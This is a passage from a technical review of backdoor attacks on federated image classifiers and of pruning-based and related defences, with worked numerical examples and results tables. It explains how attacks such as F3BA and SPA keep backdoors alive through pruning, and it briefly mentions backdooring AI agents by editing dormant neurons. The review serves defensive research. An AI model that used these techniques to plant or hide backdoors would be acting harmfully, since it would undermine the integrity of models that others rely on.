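The designers did not report testing an attacker that both used active neurons and limited its weights. Such an attacker could also send false rankings. The designers argue that the neurons supporting the right label outnumber the attacker's, which implies that the attack would fail.

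That prediction is less certain when the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "9" on an image of a nine, and ten others each add 1 to the score for "1" on an image of a one. On an image of a nine, the trigger could halve the output of the first ten, lowering the score for "9" to 5, and raise the output of each of the other ten from 0 to 0.6, bringing the score for "1" to 6. The model then answers "1", although no neuron has responded more strongly than it does on ordinary images. Pruning would keep all 20 neurons because they are active on clean data.

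Training might not find such a solution, or might find one only by lowering clean accuracy. A malicious client's changes also have to survive being averaged with honest updates. The client's best opportunity would probably be during fine-tuning, when it has the pruned network and can compute its weight limits directly.

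## Independent attacks tested against pruning, 2023 to 2026

Wu and colleagues gave no figures for their own adaptive tests, so the better evidence on determined attackers comes from other researchers. A backdoor can survive pruning if it shares neurons with the main task, as in the pruning-aware attack of 2018. It can also survive in weights that the main task hardly needs, if those weights are spread over so many neurons that deleting the dormant ones leaves most of the weights in place. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023), the most direct independent test of the federated method, mainly concerns the second kind of backdoor.

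### Small changes in every layer

Fang and Chen call their attack F3BA, short for focused flip federated backdoor attack. The malicious client looks in every layer for the weights that matter least to the ordinary task, which it judges to be those that have been moving towards zero during training. It changes only 1% of the weights in convolutional layers and 0.1% in fully connected ones. The client reverses the signs of some of these weights so that the trigger produces a stronger response, then trains the model to connect that response with the target label. It also adjusts the trigger's pixels to suit the model.

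Suppose a filter has three such weights, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, and the trigger supplies an input of 1 to each. Their contributions add up to zero, but if the attacker reverses the two negative signs, they add up to 0.06. No weight has become larger in magnitude, and the filter's hundreds of other weights respond to clean images as before. Small increases like this across many filters and layers can produce a strong signal.

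Federated pruning is poorly suited to finding such changes. The server judges a whole neuron by its activity on clean images, so it keeps an active neuron that remains active after a few of its weights are changed. The server also prunes only the last convolutional layer, while the attack changes weights in every layer. The trigger's signal still has to pass through that last convolutional layer, so pruning could block it if it passed only through dormant neurons, but the attack doesn't confine it to them. Extreme-weight adjustment is also poorly suited to finding these changes. If the layer's mean weight is near zero, reversing a weight's sign leaves it about as far from the mean as before, although later training can change the weight's size.

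This reasoning follows from the design of the attack. Fang and Chen did not measure which neurons carried the backdoor, so some of those neurons may have been active on clean images. They give the more general explanation that pruning cannot precisely target the parameters the backdoor depends on.

### Three attacks on a model pruned during training

Fang and Chen describe a defence that combines rank aggregation with the removal of outlying weights, though their name for it, FedMV pruning, suggests majority voting. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with non-IID data drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at $\alpha=1$. The server picked clients at random in each round, so not every round included an attacker. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The triggers were squares of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 pixels.

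Fang and Chen compared F3BA with the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues and with Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack that plants the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom update. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks got past the pruning with similar clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, F3BA succeeded again, but the other two soon became less successful as training continued. Fang and Chen plotted these results without listing the numbers.

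Pruning probably contributed little to the decline on Tiny-ImageNet, because the distributed attack failed in the same setting even when the server used no defence. Fang and Chen think honest updates overpowered the malicious ones.

On CIFAR-10, both F3BA and the distributed attack survived pruning, although the distributed attack reverses no signs and uses a fixed trigger. Wu and colleagues had greatly weakened the same distributed attack on CIFAR-10 with pruning and weight adjustment. F3BA's special design therefore cannot fully explain why pruning failed in the later test.

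Fang and Chen also measured how much each part of F3BA contributes against CRFL, a defence that limits the size of the model's weights and adds random noise to them. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to which parts matter against pruning. The table shows attack success in per cent.

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10, 50 rounds | CIFAR-10, 100 rounds | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
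| Training on triggered images only | 87.0 | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| With sign reversal | 88.9 | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| With sign reversal and an adjusted trigger | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

On CIFAR-10, reversing signs added no more than two percentage points, while adjusting the trigger added at least ten. Both mattered on Tiny-ImageNet. Wu and colleagues used only fixed patterns in their tests with one to nine pixels, so those tests provide little evidence about triggers that an attacker fits to the model.

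F3BA was less effective when attackers were rarer. With four malicious clients among 100 and no defence, it reached a success rate of 75% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet after 100 rounds, though both figures were still rising. The distributed attack reached 24% and 30%, respectively. More skewed data made F3BA more effective and lowered the model's clean accuracy.

### Pruning repeatedly or once at the end

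Wu and colleagues pruned the model once, after training. In Fang and Chen's test, clients sent rankings along with their local models during training, and the server erased outlying weights every few rounds. Attackers could therefore see what the server had removed and rebuild the backdoor in what was left.

This is close to the federated fine-tuning that Wu and colleagues tried, which raised attack success on CIFAR-10. If the server prunes after the last round and does not retrain, attackers have no such opportunity. F3BA might also survive pruning without retraining because its changes are spread so widely, but Fang and Chen's experiment does not test this.

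Repeated pruning also caused sudden drops in clean accuracy in some rounds, which Fang and Chen attribute to the server zeroing large weights that the main task needed. Even without an attack, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 71.7% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 32.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Wu and colleagues had lost only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 with pruning and adjustment. Fang and Chen mention no accuracy check for deciding when to stop pruning, and do not report how many neurons the server deleted or what threshold it used for extreme weights. The sudden drops suggest that the server was not tuning these settings as the designers intended.

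The implementation may also have pruned the wrong filters. According to the main text, the server pruned the filters with the larger average ranks, but according to the appendix, the least active filter had the smallest rank. Together, these descriptions imply that the server deleted the most active filters, which would damage clean accuracy and leave dormant backdoor neurons in place. This may only be a mistake in the description, especially as the two versions of the original paper also disagree about the direction of the ranking. But an error of this kind in the code would explain both the loss of accuracy and the survival of an ordinary distributed backdoor.

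The experiment is good evidence against pruning every few rounds with fixed settings, provided the ranking was in the right order. It is much weaker evidence about a single careful pruning at the end.

Fang and Chen recommend CRFL or Bulyan, an aggregation rule that discards outlying updates, when clean accuracy matters less, but these alternatives also have serious drawbacks. Bulyan held F3BA to about 10% success with two attackers among 20 clients, but with four attackers F3BA reached 61% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet after 100 rounds. Bulyan also lowered clean accuracy more than pruning did, even without an attack.

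### Backdoors in redundant weights

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, put the backdoor in weights that the main task is least likely to disturb. They call these weights redundant "neurons", using "neuron" to mean a single weight. A malicious client watches the global model for several rounds and picks weights that have barely changed and that affect triggered inputs more than clean ones. It then trains the backdoor into only those weights.

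The attack, which changes only selected weights, was tested on retina disease detection, face recognition, loan status prediction and the detection of malicious comments. With fewer than 20% of the weights selected, it succeeded on more than 88% of triggered inputs in all four tasks. It also did less harm to the main task than changing the whole model. In face recognition, where each person's pictures belonged to a single client, accuracy fell by 21 points in the round of the attack, compared with 46 when the attacker changed every weight.

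For the pruning defence, they used fine-pruning, the single-model method of Liu and colleagues, and ranked neurons on one client's data. They left out the fine-tuning step because retraining on so little data greatly reduced accuracy. They ran their defence tests mainly on the retina task, which had ten clients, and published the pruning results as curves.

Attack success dropped sharply once more than 40% of the neurons were pruned, and sooner than it did for a backdoor trained into the whole model. The original theory predicts this, because weights that the main task hardly uses tend to be pruned early. But clean accuracy also fell noticeably, whereas in the 2018 experiments the defender could delete over two-thirds of the layer with little loss.

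Shi and colleagues blame the partial data, saying that one client's images give an inaccurate picture of which neurons matter for the main task, especially if the data is non-IID. But they describe the retina data as IID, so skew can't explain the loss on that task. The cause might be a small sample, or the network may have had less spare capacity than those of 2018. Shi and colleagues didn't test combining rankings from all ten clients, which Wu and colleagues propose, or using a separate dataset on the server, which the later defence FLAIN assumes is available. Either might have produced a better pruning order.

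They also did not test Wu and colleagues' extreme-weight adjustment, which deletes high weights and might remove some of those the attacker increases. To make the backdoor last, their attacker increases the weights along the paths that the trigger activates most. They point out that deleting low weights would not stop the attack, because the chosen weights may be high.

Neurotoxin also relies on parameters that seldom change, yet it survived the federated defence on CIFAR-10 in Fang and Chen's test. This does not necessarily contradict the sharp drop that Shi and colleagues found. A weight can stay almost constant during training while its neuron responds strongly to clean images, and pruning by activation will keep such a neuron. Fang and Chen's attackers could also restore the backdoor between prunings.

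The same uncertainty affects newer attacks on dormant neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) plants backdoors in AI agents, outside federated learning, by editing neurons that have little effect on ordinary predictions. The paper accepts that such neurons are candidates for pruning, but cautions that this does not show whether any particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

Attackers can also use the trigger to separate the backdoor from the main task. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep adapting the trigger so that the model's outputs for an image with and without it differ as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images under each of six defences. All six work on client updates during training, so the results do not show whether this backdoor ends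 up in neurons that pruning would remove.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the main task

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that pruning may be less effective against pruning-aware attackers. Some recent federated attacks also seem likely to make pruning less effective, although they were designed to evade filters on client updates.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an attack called Chironex in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*. The malicious client uses activation values to find neurons that contribute strongly to the backdoor but not to the main task. It then penalises their weights during training, which makes the backdoor rely on other neurons. A second penalty keeps the whole model close to one trained on clean data.

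On Fashion-MNIST, Chironex succeeded 97.6% of the time against FLAME, with clean accuracy of 90.7%. Without the penalty on backdoor neurons, it succeeded about 20% of the time. Qiao and colleagues also tested it against norm clipping and three other aggregation defences, but not against pruning.

Its design makes the outcome of such a test hard to predict. Neurons that contribute strongly to both tasks are not penalised, so training may favour them, and pruning has to keep them. But the backdoor could also spread thinly over many neurons that are dormant on clean images, and pruning could delete those.

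*Spa* (2025) presents an attack designed more directly to make the backdoor share neurons with normal classification. It trains the model to represent triggered images the same way as genuine images of the target class. If the target is "airplane", a picture of a dog with the trigger should produce nearly the same internal features as a picture of an airplane. The model needs the neurons that produce those features to recognise airplanes, so a server that deletes dormant neurons should leave them in place.

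The experiments used 100 clients, one of them malicious, and the server selected that client only about ten times. Attack success still exceeded 98% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, both with no defence and against each of six defences. It stayed above 99% in undefended tests with Dirichlet $\alpha$ values from 0.5 to 1,000, so the attack did not depend on a particular split of the data.

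These results bear on Wu and colleagues' argument that a backdoor confined to active neurons would need extreme weights. The number of correctly classified images in the target class changed by three out of 1,000, which suggests that a backdoor can imitate a class's normal features with little loss of accuracy on that class. When the researchers removed the part of the training that protects clean features, clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.5% and attack success fell from 99.9% to 56.7%. This is consistent with a backdoor that relies on the same features as the main task. But the researchers did not measure the activity of individual neurons, and none of the six defences was pruning.

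Tests on single models do include pruning. Two of them involve machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), the attacker can use unlearning to withdraw the backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor stays inactive until unlearning removes the influence of the examples suppressing it.

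Both works tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of photographs, and neither found a setting that removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. Once the backdoor in the 2026 attack was active, attack success stayed high over a wide range of pruning. It fell clearly only after the defender had deleted many neurons, by which point clean accuracy had also dropped substantially. This pattern would arise if the backdoor and the clean task shared neurons, as they did in the pruning-aware attack of 2018.

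A malicious client faces a harder task than these attackers because its changes must survive averaging with honest updates. SPA suggests that a client can do this with a backdoor built on normal features. None of the works discussed here reports the direct test, which would be to run the full federated procedure, with client rankings, pruning and weight adjustment after the last round, on a model backdoored with SPA.

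## The cost in clean accuracy when clients hold different data, 2020 to 2026

A server stops pruning when clean accuracy falls, so the accuracy lost with each deleted neuron limits how much of a backdoor the server can remove. Non-IID data can increase that loss, because a neuron that one class depends on can look dormant to most clients.

### How a needed neuron ends up near the front of the queue

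Suppose again that three clients in ten have sevens, and that one neuron responds strongly only to that digit. If those three clients give it rank 45 out of 50 and the other seven give it rank 8, its mean rank is

$$\frac{3\times 45+7\times 8}{10}=19.1$$

and its share of votes to keep is 0.3 at any pruning rate from 16% up to 90%. A neuron that is mildly useful for every digit might get rank 25 from all ten clients. The server would delete the neuron for sevens first, although the model can probably spare the other one more easily.

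The table shows how the result changes with the number of classes per client, assuming the two ranks stay at 45 and 8 and the sevens are spread evenly.

| Classes per client | Clients with sevens | Mean rank | Share of votes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 19.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 33.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45.0 | 1.0 |

A random assignment is less even than this. If each of ten clients draws three digits independently, each digit has a 12% chance of going to exactly one client. So in a typical run, about one digit in ten depends on a single client's report, and that client may be the attacker.

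Splitting data among clients with a Dirichlet distribution can cause the same problem, because a few examples of a class barely raise the neuron's average activation. Suppose the neuron averages 4.0 on sevens and 0.1 on everything else. A client whose images are 2% sevens records an average of 0.18, close to the 0.10 recorded by a client with no sevens.

Ranking also discards the size of each activation, which would have protected the neuron from pruning. In the three-class case, a client with sevens records an average activation of 1.4, and the mean over all ten clients is 0.49. If the server averaged activations, this neuron would place above one that averages 0.3 on every client, but seven of the ten clients rank it lower. Using ranks stops one malicious client from distorting the order with a huge number, but it also hides how much three honest clients need the neuron.

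Voting can give a different deletion order from ranking, depending on the pruning rate. Suppose all ten clients give a backdoor neuron rank 20. If the server uses mean rank, it deletes the neuron for sevens first, because that neuron's mean rank is lower, at 19.1. If the server uses votes at a pruning rate of 50%, every client votes to delete the backdoor neuron, so the server deletes it first. At 30%, every client votes to keep the backdoor neuron, and the server again deletes the neuron for sevens first.

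Deleting neurons that serve one class can ruin accuracy on that class, as it did in the unlearning experiment by Wang, Guo and colleagues. But they chose those neurons deliberately, whereas a server that prunes dormant neurons would remove them only by mistake. The network may also have other neurons that recognise the same class.

### One point overall can be ten points in one class

With ten equally common classes, overall accuracy is the average of the ten class accuracies:

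$$A=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10}A_c$$

If accuracy on sevens falls from 98% to 88% and accuracy on the other digits stays the same, overall accuracy falls by one point. The rule Wu and colleagues used on MNIST stops pruning only when accuracy drops by more than 1% between checks, so pruning would continue.

The loss can also build up. Three deletions might each lower accuracy on sevens by nine points, taking it from 98% to 71%. Each deletion lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points, so none triggers the rule, but together they lower it by 2.7 points. Pruning alone reduced accuracy by about that much on average in the MNIST experiments, and an average of that size could mean a small loss on every digit or a severe loss on one.

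Clients that hold the class lose the most accuracy. A client whose data is one-third sevens would lose nine percentage points on its own images, while clients without sevens would lose nothing. This matters in federated learning because those clients may have been included for their rare classes.

A server with labelled validation data can measure each class's accuracy separately and stop pruning when any class's accuracy has fallen too far. This takes more images than measuring overall accuracy. A set of 1,000 validation images with 100 of each digit is enough to notice a ten-point fall, but if there are only 20 of each, a single mistake changes that digit's accuracy by five points.

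### What the original experiments leave out

Wu and colleagues wrote in their 2020 preprint that the effect of pruning is "highly dependent on the data distribution among clients", and in the 2022 version that three labels per client is much more challenging to defend than the other settings. Neither version gives results to support this. They compared three, five and seven labels per client only in training without a defence, where clean accuracy and attack success both ended above 98% in all three settings. The defence tests all use three labels per client and do not report accuracy for individual classes.

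The results don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from skew. Clean accuracy fell 5.3 points on Fashion-MNIST from pruning alone, but only 0.5 points on average on CIFAR-10, which had the same number of classes per client. It rose slightly in two of the nine CIFAR-10 attacks. Evidently, pruning doesn't always reduce clean accuracy much when each client holds three classes.

In one of the worst cases, an attack that made the model read 9 as 5, pruning and weight adjustment lowered clean accuracy by 11.9 points. No digit makes up more than about 11.4% of the MNIST test set, so the loss must have involved at least two digits. Pruning may not have been the main cause, because accuracy fell only 2.7 points in a separate test of pruning alone against the same attack. Either the weight adjustment caused most of the loss or the two runs differed considerably.

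The attack that made the model classify 3 as 9 gives better evidence about the pruning order. Clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points when Wu and colleagues used ranks but by only 1.4 when they used votes, even though voting deleted two more neurons. Ranking must have removed some neurons that the model needed, while voting either kept those neurons or left others that made up for their loss. Skewed reports would produce this kind of error, but confirming that they did so here would require accuracies for each digit or a ranking made on pooled data.

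### FLAIN reverses updates instead of deleting neurons

Ding and colleagues designed FLAIN for servers that have a small clean dataset of their own. Like pruning, it finds neurons that activate weakly on clean inputs, but it reverses the changes training made to their weights instead of removing the neurons. They applied it to the first fully connected layer after the convolutions, where each input has its own set of outgoing weights.

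The server runs its clean images through the finished global model and records how active each input to that layer is. It then reverses the weight updates of every input whose activity is below a low threshold. It repeats this, raising the threshold by 0.0001 each time, until accuracy on the clean images has fallen by more than a set tolerance, which was at most 3.5 percentage points in the experiments.

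If a weight started at $w_0$ and training changed it by $u$, the two repairs can be written as

$$\text{trained: } w_0+u\qquad \text{pruned: } 0\qquad \text{reversed: } w_0-u$$

A weight that started at 0.02 and rose by 0.30 would go from 0.32 to −0.28.

A simplified example suggests why reversing inputs can succeed where deleting them fails. Suppose the trigger activates three inputs, each adding 4 to the score of the attacker's label, and the correct label otherwise leads by 3. Only two of the inputs are dormant on clean images. Deleting those two leaves a push of 4, so the attack still works. If their starting weights were near zero, reversing the two inputs changes their combined push from +8 to about −8, which more than cancels the third input's +4. The defender can therefore leave the third input, which clean images also need, unchanged.

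By the same arithmetic, reversing a useful input by mistake does more harm than deleting it. If an input adds 2 to the score for "7" on pictures of sevens, deleting it lowers that score by 2, while reversing it lowers the score by 4. FLAIN therefore depends heavily on clean data that includes every class. Ding and colleagues gave the server 60 images of each CIFAR-10 class and 20 of each class in the other datasets, all from the validation data. When they tested 20 to 80 images per class, 20 were enough, and adding more improved the results only marginally.

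### Pruning and FLAIN on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues compared FLAIN with ordinary pruning of the same layer. They used ten clients, four of them malicious, and tested three attacks that made the model misclassify class 0 (airplanes, in CIFAR-10) as class 5, 6 or 7 (dogs, frogs or horses). They drew the non-IID split from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.5$. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

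| Data | Attack | No defence | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 0 read as 5 | 85.6 / 97.3 | 85.0 / 84.1 | 85.1 / 0.1 |
| IID | 0 read as 6 | 84.3 / 97.4 | 82.9 / 14.5 | 83.2 / 0.0 |
| IID | 0 read as 7 | 85.4 / 97.1 | 81.2 / 65.3 | 82.8 / 0.3 |
| Non-IID | 0 read as 5 | 77.7 / 91.9 | 73.2 / 79.2 | 75.1 / 1.9 |
| Non-IID | 0 read as 6 | 79.4 / 94.3 | 72.4 / 88.6 | 74.6 / 1.8 |
| Non-IID | 0 read as 7 | 80.1 / 97.4 | 75.2 / 92.2 | 78.4 / 1.7 |

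Pruning cost 2.1 points of clean accuracy on average with IID data and 5.5 with non-IID data, and in the non-IID tests it bought very little. FLAIN cost 1.4 and 3.0 points and almost eliminated the backdoor every time. (The paper's text gives FLAIN's average loss with IID data as 0.6%, which does not match these results.)

Ding and colleagues used a centralised attack for the IID tests and the distributed attack for the non-IID ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of skewed data on pruning. The jump from 14.5% to 88.6% in the second attack could come from the change in data or the change in attack. Running the same attack on both kinds of data would have separated the two effects.

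This pruning baseline also differs from the method of Wu and colleagues in that the server ranks neurons on its own balanced, clean images, so no client can distort the order by lying or by lacking a class. The 5.5-point loss therefore can't have come from skewed reports, and it doesn't show how large a loss such reports would cause. Skewed training data may have affected the network itself, which was already five to eight points less accurate before any repair and may have had fewer redundant neurons.

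A good ranking isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. In this comparison, even with IID data and balanced images to rank on, pruning left two of the three CIFAR-10 backdoors mostly working. FLAIN selected inputs by the same criterion, low activation on clean images, and did far better. So these inputs had a large influence on the backdoor, but deleting them did too little to remove it within the accuracy loss the server could accept.

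A balanced validation set didn't fully control the loss of accuracy either. FLAIN's clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points in one case, although the tolerance was at most 3.5. The sample may have understated the damage, since 3.5 points is just 21 of 600 images, or the last reversal may have overshot the limit.

### Where skew did little harm

On MNIST and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, the same pruning baseline kept attack success at or below 3% with both kinds of data and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that rank-based pruning failed against 13 of 18 attacks on MNIST.

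The server's balanced data may explain part of the contrast, but the choice of layer probably explains more. Wu and colleagues deleted whole channels of a convolutional layer, and each channel covers every position in the image. An input to the first fully connected layer normally represents one channel at one position. A trigger on the blank margin of a digit image activates inputs that stay inactive for ordinary digits, so the server can delete those inputs and keep the rest of the channel. Colour photographs seldom have blank margins, which would help explain why the method did so much worse on CIFAR-10.

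The Fashion-MNIST results fall in between. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 1.2 points with both IID and non-IID data, but the attack success that remained was higher with non-IID data, at 56.0%, 68.5% and 77.0%, compared with 0.2%, 54.4% and 3.8% in the three IID tests. The change of attack may again explain the difference.

Ding and colleagues found that FLAIN's clean accuracy also depends on the share of the attackers' images that carry a trigger, a factor separate from how the clients' data differ. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the distributed attack and 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. FLAIN lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points when the share was 20%, by 1.9 points at 40% and by 0.9 points at 60%. Removing a backdoor may therefore reduce accuracy more when attackers poison fewer of their images. Attack success ended at 3.1% or lower in all three cases.

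### Skewed data in pruning for compression

Researchers who prune federated models to fit small devices have studied data skew more directly. They prune for size and usually retrain afterward, so their results apply only indirectly to removing backdoors.

*Distributed Pruning Towards Tiny Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2022) describes FedTiny, a method for choosing a pruned network when the server can't see the clients' data. According to the paper, poor choices arise when the server uses one dataset to decide what to prune and the clients then train on another. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network that kept only 1% of its weights, earlier methods lost much more accuracy as the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ shrank. FedTiny, in which clients help choose among several candidate networks, did best throughout.

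SynFlow, one of the methods that deteriorated, uses no data to decide what to prune. Skewed data cannot have biased its choices, so at least some of the decline must have another cause. Training is the obvious candidate, since skew also lowers the accuracy of unpruned models. A fall in accuracy as skew increases is therefore weak evidence of biased pruning unless the experiment separates skew's effect on pruning from its effect on training.

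*Towards Superior Pruning Performance in Federated Learning with Discriminative Data* (Yang, 2025) comes closer to doing so. The established Adaptive method first prunes the model coarsely using one client's data, then refines the pruning with all the clients. When Yang left out the single-client step, the heavily pruned models became significantly more accurate. That step had evidently removed connections whose loss later rounds could not make up for. Yang also notes that this bias can arise even with IID data, because one client's sample may be too small to be representative.

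Yang's own method, DDPruneFL, asks every client to score every connection. Each client first picks out the image regions that matter most for classification, then uses them to compute

$$s(w)=\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\cdot w\right|$$

where $F$ is the model's error on that client's data. The score estimates how much the error would change if the connection disappeared. The server averages the scores and prunes the lowest over 20 iterations, with training in between. On four datasets, including ones with non-IID data, the resulting models were more accurate than those of the other pruning methods at high levels of compression.

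This supports Wu and colleagues' decision to consult all clients, and it fits Shi and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which ranking neurons on one client's data noticeably reduced accuracy. But DDPruneFL averages scores rather than ranks, so a few clients can protect a connection that matters greatly to them. Yang's setting had no attackers, but a malicious client could use the same freedom to protect a backdoor with an enormous score.

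### Do the broader studies of defences answer the question?

Two recent studies systematically examine federated defences under non-IID data, and both concern filtering. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods that try to identify malicious clients before the server combines their updates, using the distributed attack or a semantic one under six kinds of skew. The defences became significantly less effective, and the paper concludes that such methods cannot be relied on to stop backdoors in realistic conditions. It explicitly excludes repairs made after aggregation, such as fine-pruning.

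One of their reasons was that filtering is especially sensitive to differences between clients' data. That is fair for repairs the server makes alone, but in federated neuron pruning the same differences also distort the pruning order. When clients' data are very skewed, the server most needs a repair that works after training, but the client reports used for pruning are also least reliable.

Their six skew settings cover clients with different classes, clients with different-looking examples of the same classes, clients with different amounts of data, and a mixture of these. Yang's compression tests included handwriting from different people, but the tests of pruning against backdoors discussed here simulate only clients with different classes. Different amounts of data could matter a good deal, because rank aggregation counts every client equally. A client with 50 images affects the pruning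 order as much as one with 5,000, although its averages are much noisier. Equal weighting could also help a rare class if small clients hold it.

*BackDFL* (2026) is a benchmark for decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models directly, without a central server. On a German traffic sign dataset with IID data, six defences kept the success rate of an optimised-trigger attack below 10%. With non-IID data, only two defences in the benchmark stayed below the threshold for failure. Methods that assume honest updates resemble each other declined the most.

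When clients hold different data, filtering their updates can reduce clean accuracy far more than pruning has. In non-IID tests by Ding and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the filtering rule Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours, left clean accuracy at 33% to 37%, compared with 72% to 75% after pruning. A model that follows one client at a time has little chance of learning classes that the client lacks. Krum held attack success to between 4% and 25%, but it left the model too inaccurate to be useful.

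Better filters avoid this. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that repairs after aggregation, including pruning, often damage performance on the main task, but it does not test pruning. Its own filter would be hard for pruning to match. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data from 200 clients, the filter reduced the success rates of three attacks to 3.4% or less and kept clean accuracy within 2.3 points of the undefended model's. Fang and Chen's repeated pruning lowered clean accuracy by 8.4 points on the same dataset even without an attack, though the settings may have been poorly chosen. FAROS requires access to each client's update and assumes that most of the clients chosen in each round are honest.

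A server can also avoid the loss from pruning by leaving the neurons in place. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, use dormant neurons to detect triggered inputs. They measure how active those neurons normally are on a small clean dataset, set a threshold for each class, and reject any input that pushes activity above it. They report detecting every triggered image in a model with 90% clean accuracy and 99% attack success, and describe the method as robust to non-IID data. Because the model's weights don't change, no class loses accuracy through missing neurons. However, the detector can reject clean images by mistake, and skew could still contribute to these errors if the clean dataset has too few examples of a class to set its threshold well.

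## Other ways to locate or use backdoor neurons, 2021 to 2026

Low activation on clean images is an unreliable sign of a backdoor neuron. Useful neurons can look dormant to clients that have no images of a certain class, and backdoor neurons can be active on clean images. Ding and colleagues still relied on low activation, but reversed weight updates instead of deleting neurons. Other researchers have looked for a more reliable sign, or for another use of the neurons they find.

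### Sensitivity to small weight changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that cause errors when their weights change slightly. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, keep $\delta$ and $\xi$ within a small limit, and choose the values that most increase the error on clean images. On CIFAR-10, changes within the same limit caused more errors in two backdoored ResNet-18 networks than in a clean one. Most of the backdoored networks' wrong answers were the attacker's target label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

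Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted input of 5.0 on clean images and has a bias of −5.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If its weights grow by 10% and its bias shrinks by 10%, the sum becomes 5.5 − 4.68 = 0.82, and the neuron starts pushing clean images towards the attacker's label. An idle neuron with a weighted input of 0.3 and a bias of −2.0 also looks dormant on clean images, but it is not sensitive to the same changes and stays at zero.

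To decide what to prune, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. They train the masks to keep the error $L$ on clean images low both with and without the worst-case changes:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The defender then deletes the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to train, and 500 clean images are enough.

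Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang's method reduced average attack success from 97.6% to 1.2%, while fine-pruning with the same 500 images left it at 21.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points with their method and 2.0 points with fine-pruning. The gap in attack success was widest for a trigger blended into the whole image, where fine-pruning left it at 65.4% and their method left it at 0.5%.

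### Neurons whose inputs fall into two groups

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examines the values that neurons compute before applying the activation function. For most neurons, these values roughly follow a bell curve, and adding the trigger to the images hardly moves it. For a backdoor neuron, the values from triggered images form a second group some distance from the values from clean images.

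A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the two groups directly. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a mixture of two groups has lower entropy than a single bell curve with the same variance.

A defender who has only the model and some clean images can use its batch normalisation layers. These store the mean and variance of each channel's values over the training data, which included the triggered images. For an ordinary neuron, the stored values should match those measured on clean images. Zheng and colleagues score the mismatch as

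$$D=\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{stored}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}^2+(\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{stored}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{stored}}^2}-\frac12$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Suppose a backdoor neuron's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and a tenth of the training images carry the trigger. The layer will have stored a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.6, which gives a score of about 0.58. An ordinary neuron scores close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the defender deletes neurons that score more than three standard deviations above their layer's average.

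The table averages the results that Zheng and colleagues report for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 98.3% of the time before any defence.

| Method | Data used | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 500 clean images | 5.8 points | 50.5% |
| Sensitivity to weight changes | 500 clean images | 1.7 points | 20.7% |
| Mismatch with stored statistics | 500 clean images | 0.4 points | 3.2% |
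| Entropy | Poisoned training set | 0.4 points | 2.5% |

Sensitivity did worse here than in Wu and Wang's own tests, largely because an attack that gives each class a different target label still succeeded 86.2% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, the stored statistics removed six backdoors almost completely, but a seventh, whose trigger imitates a reflection, still succeeded 23.8% of the time. Ten clean images were enough for three of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

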